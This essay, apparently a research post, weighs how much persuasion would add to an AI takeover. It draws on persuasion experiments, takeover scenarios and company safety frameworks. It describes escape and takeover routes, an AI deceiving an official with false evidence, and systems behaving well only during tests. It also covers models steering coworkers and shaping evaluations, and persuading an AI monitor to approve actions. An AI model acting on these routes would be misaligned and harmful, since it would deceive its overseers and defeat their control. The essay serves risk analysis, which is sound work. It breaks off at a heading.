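If either persuasion or force is enough for a takeover, persuasion matters most when the system is middling at everything, and hardly at all once it is almost certain to win by force. One commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes roughly this view, expecting that a system produced by an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would have many other ways to beat us. But if the system needs both persuasion and force, persuasion matters more as its other abilities improve.

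Even if AI will be good at everything, persuasion is unimportant only if the other abilities can replace it.

It's also unclear whether the abilities will arrive together. Forethought researchers think that once AI can do AI research, progress could be so fast that superhuman weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking all appear at around the same time. But Davidson told AXRP that studies putting AI close to the top 1% of human persuaders had surprised him, because he hadn't thought developers were training for it. He was citing the studies from memory, so his remark is better evidence of how his views changed than of how persuasive AI was.

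Davidson expects strategic planning to come later than coding and mathematics, where a system quickly finds out whether its answer was right. AI systems have learned what persuades people from huge numbers of conversations, but political plans play out slowly in a complicated society and give them less to learn from directly. If he's right, AI systems could for a while be much better at persuasion than at strategy, but a persuasive system with poor judgment could easily persuade people to do things that didn't help it.

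### When speeding things up decides the outcome

Even if persuasion only speeds up a takeover, it can make the takeover more likely to succeed, because people have less time to notice and stop it. Suppose a misaligned system needs 24 months to build up enough hard power to win, and each month there is a 5% chance that someone discovers the plan and shuts it down. The system gets through all 24 months with probability 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. If persuasion halves the time it needs, the probability rises to 0.95¹², or about 54%, even though the system could have done everything without persuasion.

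How much the speedup helps depends on how closely people are watching. If the chance of discovery is only 1% a month, a takeover that needs 24 months succeeds 79% of the time. Shortening it to 12 months through persuasion raises that to 89%, a gain of 10 points. Persuasion could also lower the monthly chance of discovery, which would matter more if people were watching closely.

Persuasion would matter even more if a takeover needed a step that only persuasion could accomplish. Such a step would most likely come early, when people are still deciding whether to use an AI system and what to connect it to. But a system might not need to persuade anyone to use it. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. Given the right rewards, the chimps can design vaccines, invent clean energy technology and win elections for people. Even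 if everyone knew the chimps might seize power given the chance, it would be hard to leave them in the laboratory while a pandemic was killing people. Anyone who refused their help would also lose to someone who accepted it.

Getting through safety tests may not take much persuasive skill either. Carlsmith's report describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from reproducing too quickly. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing until it was over. They had no idea that Ofria existed, so they can't have been trying to persuade him, but they fooled him anyway. An AI system that behaved well only during tests could do the same without being a good talker. Under the broad definition this would still count as persuasion,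 which makes it much harder to imagine a takeover without any persuasion.

An AI system might be deployed because it is useful and passes tests, but that might not give it control of an army. In Davidson's example, the president gets his loyal robots because he already holds office and can punish people who object, but an AI system holds no office. It could try to rig the robots' software without anyone noticing, but Davidson told AXRP that this might be very hard. A modern army would use hundreds of different AI systems to run different kinds of equipment, and the military would check the designs for weaknesses. If rigging and hacking both turned out to be too hard, the system would need somebody with authority to hand over control. Persuasion would then do more than speed up the takeover, and it would be indispensable if neither a bribe nor a threat could get that person to agree.

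## The view that persuasion adds little

Some people expect persuasion to make very little difference to whether an AI takeover succeeds, for two separate reasons. One is that AI systems can change minds in experiments but not much outside them. The other is that an AI system able to take over would have faster ways of doing it than persuasion.

Persuasion could add little because it is weak or because it is redundant, but these two reasons have opposite implications for the overall risk. Suppose again that either persuasion or hard power is enough for a takeover, and that the two are independent. If persuasion works 5% of the time and hard power 10%, an attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%, and persuasion adds 4.5 percentage points of that. If persuasion works 50% of the time and hard power 90%, the attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 95%, and persuasion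 adds 5 points. Someone who thinks persuasion is weak therefore has a reason to worry less about AI, but someone who thinks it is redundant may be more worried than anybody, because they expect hard power to succeed without it.

A failed AI election campaign is some evidence that persuasion is weak, but it doesn't help us judge whether persuasion is redundant. For that, we'd need to know how well AI can hack, design weapons and run factories.

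### Getting people to listen

Simon accepts that AI can change minds, but he thinks that is the "easy" part. He considers it harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to shift a view they already hold. He expects these bottlenecks to limit AI's persuasive power for the foreseeable future, whether people use it to spread conspiracy theories or to talk others out of them. He also thinks the experimental effects are less dramatic than they sound. He compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about it but still preferring white wine.

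Tadepalli makes a similar argument about the experiments themselves, which he calls "easy-mode persuasion". The participants have agreed to give their attention to a long conversation full of information, and they trust the AI as a source by default. Their willingness to take part also suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. A political canvasser, by contrast, has to get people to listen before they shut the door. Tadepalli looked for AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterms and in foreign influence operations, and found almost no sign that it had worked.

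The experimental results in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation well. The paper traced the AI's advantage to how much information it could produce quickly, and found that coached experts could tie with an AI held to human speed and message length. Producing more information helps much less when the reader stops after the first line.

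But experiments may also make persuasion harder than it would be in a takeover, because researchers mostly don't let the AI lie. Linch describes a study in which researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o argue with unsuspecting users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. GPT-4o did better than about 98% of the forum's users at changing minds, whereas contractors who rated its written arguments in an earlier test had put it at around the 78th percentile. It also made up identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The study was unethical, as Linch says, but research ethics wouldn't constrain a misaligned AI. On the other hand, people go to r/ChangeMyView to have their views challenged, so the AI still didn't have to win their attention.

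### The cost of a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make the attention problem more precise. They divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller: a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay everyone to receive the message. The number of people a campaign persuades is roughly

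*people who see the invitation × share who start talking × effect on those who talk*

To estimate the middle term, the researchers advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce around 1.1 million conversations, and a lasting effect of 5 percentage points would then change about 57,000 votes. Persuading a voter this way cost somewhat less than with ordinary video advertising, but the researchers thought it would be much harder to scale up.

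The researchers favoured the chatbot in one respect by assuming that its effect in the world would be as large as in their experiments, while a video advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect. On that assumption, a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million people would win 21,000 votes. The median expert they consulted expected an advertisement to keep 14%, which would raise the figure to 294,000. Their conclusion that chatbots weren't yet a much greater threat than existing campaign methods therefore looks fairly safe for 2025.

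This conclusion applies to campaigns that have to pay for each conversation, though. Chen and colleagues warn that the risk could grow as more people use chatbots and come to trust them. They report that the main chatbots already had about 121 million daily users in March 2025. An AI system that controlled what one of those chatbots wrote could reach its users without advertising.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of his 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. After eight weeks, the stealth chatbot had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation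 had moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

This is better evidence that persuasion is weak than the failed campaigns are, since the participants were already using the chatbot and it still hardly persuaded them. But the chatbot waited for one subject to come up. People who ask an AI system for advice on a decision raise the subject themselves, which may be more like the open conversation.

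### When only a few people matter

These researchers write mostly about elections and public opinion. Tadepalli mentions the worry that AI could persuade humans to act for it, but he limits his evidence to politics and social media and explicitly excludes cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. None of them estimates takeover risk. Applying their work to that risk means assuming that a takeover would need the kind of persuasion that wins elections, but it might only require persuading a handful of people in the right jobs.

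The cost of getting people's attention nearly disappears when an AI system needs to persuade only a few officials. Chen and colleagues paid a few dollars per conversation, which adds up over millions of voters. An AI system could easily spend thousands of dollars on each of ten officials. It might not have to spend anything, because officials may consult it every day.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, describes how such persuasion could work. A politician ignores an AI system's warning about an infrastructure bill, and after the state spends $40 million on emergency repairs, he learns to listen to the system. Later it tells him, falsely, that his longtime adviser is undermining him. His chief of staff has noticed the adviser missing work, a think-tank report makes the adviser's record look bad, and constituents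 send angry emails. AI influenced nearly all of this evidence. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the system gives him the weakest arguments it can find.

He is in Tadepalli's easy mode because he starts the conversation, reads the long answers and trusts the source. The system also has to fool him only occasionally, while he would have to be on guard all the time. The post's claim covers only "slightly crazy" beliefs like this one, not beliefs such as 1 + 1 = 3.

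Simon's other bottleneck, settled views, could limit persuasion more with officials than with paid volunteers, since officials often have strong opinions and staff who argue with them. But an AI system might never need to change anyone's mind about immigration or taxes, and few people have a settled view on whether a particular system should have access to a particular network.

A commenter on the post objected that human experts already advise politicians, and that many of them exaggerate threats in their own field or have political biases. The commenter said this causes problems but hasn't destroyed any democracies, and expected AI advisers to be similar unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to them almost completely. The post's writer replied that a human adviser can't reach many decision-makers at once and the politician still does most of the thinking, whereas an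 AI system could be summarising everyone's documents and conversations. The commenter accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to very capable systems, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word, since they would be trusting the AI because it was usually right.

A low estimate of persuasion risk does not necessarily mean that the estimator expects AI to have little influence over leaders. Someone could rate persuasion as a small risk because they believe AI is mediocre at changing minds, and also believe that leaders will do whatever their AI advisers recommend.

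### Averages and susceptible people

A weak average effect also doesn't show how much the most easily influenced people are affected. Kalla's stealthy chatbot had an effect equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, so on balance about one person in a hundred gave a different answer. The average can't show whether that person was already almost undecided or had come to believe whatever the chatbot said. An AI system that had the same effect on 100 million people would have about a million people who gave a different answer to choose from.

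According to *slightly super persuasion will do*, some users' intense attachments to chatbots already show which feelings an AI system could exploit, including romantic love, religious awe and the pleasure of feeling cleverer than other people. The post predicts that smarter models will affect less vulnerable people too. It also suggests that an AI system might not need many followers at first to take over if it could win over the leader of an AI company.

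The argument from susceptible people works much better for persuading the public than for persuading a particular leader. An AI system can seek out the most susceptible people in a million, but it has no such choice if it needs to persuade whoever runs a company. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is highly susceptible, and that any one of 20 people could give the system the access it needs. The chance that at least one of the 20 is susceptible is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With 200 such people, the chance rises to about 18%, or to about 87% if one person in 100 is susceptible. An average effect measured on the public isn't enough to tell which of these numbers is closest, and people who reach powerful jobs may be more or less susceptible than everyone else.

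### Faster ways to win

The argument that persuasion adds little usually starts with an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't require persuasion to be weak. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect one to bring a burst of new technology and industry, and they list bioweapons and drone swarms among the dangers. An AI system that could design and build such weapons would have less reason to spend years lobbying. It might also be in a hurry, because its developers could replace it at any time with a newer system that has different goals.

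*Attack graphs for AI takeover* (Morgan S, 2026) uses a method from computer security to map possible routes to takeover. An attack graph shows the smaller goals an attacker might reach on the way to a final one, and which of them make others possible. The paper's graph starts with a few copies of an AI system running unmonitored inside its company and ends with a weapon that gives it a decisive advantage over humans. A wildly superintelligent system could probably just build advanced nanotechnology. A somewhat weaker one might improve itself, or hack its way to more computing power and then get money online.

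Each extra route makes any single route less important. Suppose that every route, including persuasion, independently has a 30% chance of working. If there is one other route, persuasion adds 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points, to the chance that at least one works. With three others it adds 0.3 × 0.7³, about 10 points, and with six it adds less than 4. Persuasion is not redundant, though, if the system needs it for a step that every route shares, such as getting the first unmonitored copies running. Morgan S thinks hacking would be enough to expand from there, given what AI systems have already done.

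Several recent scenarios have no obvious persuasion in them. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, described one in November 2026, which Häggström (2026) summarizes in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. A swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that made it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over internet-dependent infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if development didn't slow down, and that the risk of a takeover in that time was closer to 10% than to 1%. He expects humans to have very little chance of competing with such systems. On this view, the size of a chatbot's effect on voters hardly matters.

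*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes a similar story from the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. People hand over more and more work to AI agents until a rogue swarm fully controls an AI company and the development of future systems. By then, governments and militaries may depend completely on those systems, so the swarm can seize hard power. No step requires an AI to convince anyone with an argument. But people must still choose to hand over the work and to let the military depend on AI, and they might decide differently if the systems were honest about their goals. If so, the story involves deception and is free of persuasion only in the narrow sense.

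Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, doubts that hard power would be so easy to get. He describes three ways an AI system could overcome a military:

- It could take control of existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems that the military had already put AI in charge of.
- It could build its own weapons, using automated factories or persuading enough humans to do the manufacturing.
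- It could get the military not to fight, by threatening, extorting or cajoling leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or by controlling something as dangerous as the nuclear arsenal.

Persuasion is one option in the second and third of these and hardly appears in the first. But Steckler thinks the first would become possible only very slowly. Most American military equipment is under physical guard, needs people to operate it and isn't connected to the internet. He was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, including attack helicopters and drones, and says a swarm could have disabled virtually none of it even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The military is also slow to change. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

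If Steckler is right, persuasion adds more than Christiano's scenario suggests, because an AI system would need people to operate weapons, build new ones or order soldiers to stand down. Steckler concludes that takeover is unlikely because too many unlikely things would have to happen together. An AI system improving as fast as Christiano expects might get around some of the obstacles Steckler describes, but floppy disks and locked hangars are physical obstacles, unlike hard mathematics.

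Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare test of whether AI progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to fuzzy ones, and thinks it mostly hasn't. If AI is also worse than it looks at other fuzzy tasks, such as planning a coup or running a secret organisation, some of the hard-power alternatives to persuasion would be weaker too. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks humans might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

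The two reasons for giving persuasion little weight also apply to different systems. The evidence that AI persuasion is weak comes from models of the past two years, while the argument that it is redundant is most plausible for systems far more capable than these. Neither is a strong reason to ignore persuasion in the systems in between.

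## How company risk reports and official frameworks rate persuasion

AI companies and governments have to decide now, before these arguments are settled, which abilities to test for and what to do about a model that has them. Many companies write their decisions into a frontier safety policy, a document that sets out how they will keep the risks of their most capable models at an acceptable level. The first dates from September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve. A typical policy names a few dangerous abilities and sets a threshold for each, above which a model needs stronger safeguards.

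A threshold shows which abilities a company thinks could lead to a catastrophe, though it doesn't give a probability of takeover. All three views of persuasion appear in these policies. OpenAI's first policy treated extreme persuasion as dangerous by itself, its second left persuasion out, and Google DeepMind lists manipulation as one danger among several. The comparison with takeover estimates is rough, because most of these documents cover what people could do with a persuasive AI system, while a takeover depends on how the system itself would use people.

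### OpenAI drops a category

In late 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked risks from cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological), persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI rated each risk on a scale from "low" to "critical". A model would rate "critical" for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated "high" or above after safeguards, and would stop developing one that still rated "critical".

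The critical level is effectively superpersuasion, the ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything, and the rule applied even if the model was bad at everything else. But according to AI 2027, Agent-5 would still get its way with the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. A system with only that much skill would fall well short of the critical level.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It also named several "research categories" that OpenAI thought might cause severe harm but wasn't ready to track, including long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance on tests, and undermining safeguards. Persuasion wasn't in either group. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (the rules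 for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five tests that an ability had to pass before OpenAI would track it: the danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion probably does worst on the last three. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and it is hard to trace losses like that to a persuasive chatbot. Propaganda is also very old, and its opponents can answer it while it is under way.

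A takeover, by contrast, would be severe, new and irreversible, so persuasion could pass all three tests if it made a takeover much more likely. OpenAI was clearly thinking about the danger of an AI system escaping human control, since most of the research categories are abilities that would help it do so, but it didn't include persuasion among them.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the change might mean OpenAI now sees persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought including persuasion had been one of the best things about the first version of the framework, and that other companies should have copied it. He also argued that it is a mistake to defend only against dangers one can describe in detail.

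The replacement measures suggest that OpenAI was mainly worried about propaganda and election interference. They make sense for those harms, since a company can ban a customer who runs an influence campaign. They do much less to prevent takeover, because banning customers doesn't address a misaligned system, and such a system is the least likely to follow the Model Spec when nobody is checking.

### Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse

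Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its *Frontier Safety Framework* under the name "harmful manipulation". Under the current version, 3.1 (Google DeepMind, April 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change a lot.

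Google DeepMind's framework has one part on misuse by people, which includes manipulation, and another on AI research and misalignment. The misalignment part relies on two other abilities, stealth (getting around basic oversight) and situational awareness (a model discovering and using facts about its own circumstances). Google DeepMind acts once a model has enough of both that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

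This division affects when safeguards apply. Google DeepMind requires safeguards on the use of a model that reaches a misuse threshold only if it releases the model to outsiders. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does its most important persuading on the committee that oversees it, before the public has any part in the story. Google DeepMind also has rules for high-risk use inside the company, but only stealth, situational awareness and skill at AI research trigger them.

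The company also recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for a highly manipulative model, because it expects the harm to unfold fairly slowly and thinks society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons fit a propaganda campaign, which journalists and rival politicians can see and answer, but they apply much less well to private conversations with a defence minister. Nobody else hears those conversations, and a single bad decision by the minister might be enough to cause the harm.

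Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for manipulation. The company recruited 610 people online. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. The researchers measured how much participants' opinions changed and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

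Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did better than the flashcards on most measures, and the difference between the two models wasn't statistically significant. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the level at which the company would start to worry.

The result is evidence against a sudden jump in ability, but a study of this size can't detect small improvements. If 421 people talked to each model (the number the report gives for the chatbot condition) and about half of them signed the petition, a gap of less than about 7 percentage points between the models would not be statistically significant. A gap of 7 points would matter a great deal to a political campaign, though perhaps very little to an AI system that needs help from a particular official.

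A separate test measured how often the models used manipulative techniques, whether or not the techniques worked. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google DeepMind found no evidence that this made Gemini 3 Pro more effective, and relied mainly on the effectiveness study because the threshold is about misuse. The frequency result is arguably more interesting for misalignment, because in a takeover the intention to manipulate would have to come from the model rather than from a person misusing it. This is the right kind of evidence to collect, but it is weak evidence of any intention because the models may just have been copying habits from human conversation.

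Google DeepMind assessed misalignment in another part of the same report. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth, and the company concluded that the model couldn't seriously undermine human control. One of the three threats the company considered was "decision sabotage", in which a model leads people into bad decisions. This seems very similar to manipulation, but the company didn't use the study of 610 people to assess it.

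Google DeepMind lists economic, physical, psychological and societal harms from manipulation, including damage to democracy, but doesn't explain how much of any of these would follow from a given result in the study. Its treatment of hacking is much more complete. Its researchers divided more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years into stages, then worked with experts to estimate what each stage cost and how much AI could reduce that cost. They can then use a test score to estimate roughly how much cheaper an attack would become. There is no similar set of successful AI manipulation campaigns to analyze, but researchers could do a similar analysis of historical coups or large frauds.

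Later work also separates manipulation from loss of control. Google DeepMind (2026) presented its much larger manipulation study, with 10,101 participants, as part of the same effort to track misuse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) spends about 13 pages of its misuse section assessing manipulation and covers loss of control separately. The pages on misuse safeguards have headings for hacking and weapons but none for manipulation, which suggests that the company didn't think the model needed special safeguards against it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and hacking, and covers loss of control under its own heading.

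### Anthropic starts from misalignment

The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and for AI that can do AI research, but none for persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but thought people didn't yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. Google DeepMind also considers the research immature, but set a provisional threshold anyway. The companies seem to disagree mainly about whether to set a threshold before the research matures.

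In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses whether a model has harmful goals and could act on them without being stopped, so persuasion matters only as a way of acting on them. A pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by one model, Claude Opus 4. In its 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. If that's right, the risk of a takeover is low no matter how persuasive the models are. If it's wrong, persuasion could matter a lot, and the report's conclusion would depend more heavily on what the models can do in secret.

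METR's two 2026 reviews of that report cover automated research and high-stakes misalignment. Neither is about persuasion, although either danger could involve persuading a colleague.

Anthropic has also run simulations in which models from six companies could pursue their own aims against a user's instructions. Its examples of such misbehaviour include steering a human coworker, protecting another model and shaping an evaluation. These simulations test whether a model tries to influence people, while Google DeepMind's study of 610 people tests whether a model succeeds when told to. An estimate of takeover risk needs both, because persuasion adds to the risk only if a model tries it and succeeds.

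### European and international bodies

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess four risks: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed, and so agreed to assess manipulation, about three months after removing persuasion from its own framework. Google and Anthropic also signed, and xAI accepted the chapter on safety.

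The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This is broader than most company rules, and the difference matters for takeover because persuading a few officials would count even if public opinion did not change. But the harms the code lists are damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, and it treats loss of control as a separate risk. It also leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, and sets no score above which a model counts as too persuasive.

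In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues list persuasion among the abilities relevant to loss of control and discuss manipulation as a form of malicious use. They conclude that AI can change beliefs in experiments about as well as human writers can, and that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, though not yet widely. They don't estimate how much a 10-point effect in an experiment should raise the estimated risk of losing control.

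### The Shanghai test

The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes two persuasion tests of ten models, in which the listener was another AI model. In the attitude test, a model argued with a listener that held the opposite view, and the researchers recorded how far the listener's opinion shifted. In the voting test, the model tried to change how the listener would vote.

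| Model | Average opinion shift | Moved the listener's opinion | Changed the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.97 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.96 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Grok 4 | 3.62 | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 3.37 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
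| Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |

For opinions, the researchers counted any shift in the intended direction as a success. The 98.8% figure therefore means that the listener almost always moved at least slightly, not that the model converted 98.8% of its listeners.

The two tests also rank the models differently. Doubao moved opinions least often and changed votes most often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first at moving opinions and came seventh at changing votes. If persuasion were a single skill and both tests measured it well, the rankings should be more alike.

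The researchers think the models did so well partly because the listener was easy to persuade. Developers train AI models to be agreeable and helpful, so a model may give way to an argument that a person would reject. To address this, the researchers trained two listeners on 9,566 records of human behaviour and on examples of how people reason when they resist persuasion. The average opinion shift fell by about 62% for the smaller listener and 49% for the larger one, although the persuading models were no worse than before. The size of an opinion shift therefore depends on the listener as well as the persuader, so a score against one agreeable AI model may not carry over to people.

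In an earlier edition, people discussed nine controversial topics with AI models. More capable models were generally more persuasive, and weaker ones were more likely to leave people more convinced of their original view. This is better evidence that persuasion improves as models do, but the test still measured opinions about public controversies.

The researchers are concerned with manipulation of society as a whole, through misinformation, polarisation and worse-informed decisions. They test deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research separately, and the paper doesn't connect opinion shifts to a loss of control. Someone who has moved 5 points towards a policy may still refuse to give an AI system a password. To make the connection, the researchers would need to know whether the shift lasts, whether the listener acts on it, and whether the action gives an AI system something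 it needs.

Using an AI listener makes the test less informative about elections but relevant to takeover in one way, because companies increasingly use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems. If a misaligned model could persuade its monitor to approve its actions, it might not have to persuade any people at that stage. The Shanghai results suggest that an ordinary model would be a poor monitor unless its developers had trained it to resist persuasion. But the listener in the test was debating its opinions, and a monitor that checks actions against fixed rules might be much harder to persuade.

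## What experiments and real campaigns show about AI persuasion

Most public evidence about how well AI persuades people comes from experiments with roughly the same design. Researchers pay participants to rate how much they agree with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then exchange text messages, usually for about ten minutes, with a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group does something unrelated, such as chatting with an AI about a neutral topic.

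In these experiments, recent chatbots are more persuasive than any group of people researchers have matched against them. Campaigns and propagandists who have used AI have had much weaker results. How much someone thinks persuasion could add to an AI takeover depends partly on which kind of evidence they trust more.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the study Simon describes. They collected 76,977 responses from more than 42,000 people in the UK, some of whom took part more than once.

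Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, made more difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. A group that wanted a persuasive AI might therefore not need a leading company's help.

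Instructions mattered too. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while those told to use facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

Giving the chatbot information about the listener helped surprisingly little, adding 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages weren't clearly better than a generic one. This is some evidence against the idea that AI will win people over by tailoring its arguments to each person. But the chatbots knew only things like a person's age, politics and stated reasons for a view. An assistant that had read someone's email for a year would know far more, and these experiments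 don't show how much that would help.

Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from conversation, but in the larger UK study, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

The most persuasive models and instructions also produced more false claims, but the false claims don't seem to be why they persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it didn't become more persuasive. Most political questions have plenty of real evidence on both sides, so a chatbot can argue either side without lying.

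Lying helps more when the position itself is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that was allowed to lie. The chatbots could strengthen belief in the theory as well as weaken it, but they were much worse at strengthening it when told to give only accurate information. A misaligned system arguing that it was safe would also be defending a false position, so a rule against lying would make it much less persuasive, if it followed the rule.

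### Chatbots and political advertising

A chatbot that can move people 10 points is more worrying if existing methods move them less. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. One question was whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A 30- to 60-second advertisement raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average.

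On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers substituted an estimate from their earlier experiment, 5.9 points for the advertisement compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Of the seven models, the Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Telling a chatbot to rely on information made no overall difference here and made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, so the UK result about facts and evidence may not hold for every model.

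In that earlier experiment, chatbots had done no better than advertisements. Better models may not be the reason AI overtook advertising within a year, because the chatbots in the later experiment also wrote more than twice as much and the researchers had given them different instructions. In the earlier experiment, the researchers had told the chatbot to listen, build rapport and use simple language.

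People seem harder to persuade about candidates they already know well. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published an election study in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American part, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

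Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reported that a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters about 2 points, while effects in Canadian and Polish elections were about 10 points. Scientific American reported that the largest shift was among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot question. That makes sense if fewer of them had already made up their minds.

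A four-point shift is still roughly four times the effect of a television advertisement, according to an estimate Myers and Rosenbluth reported in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*. But Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* noted that the effect had weakened a month later and that people seldom changed whom they planned to vote for. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris, for example, still wouldn't vote for her.

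### Chatbots against expert persuaders

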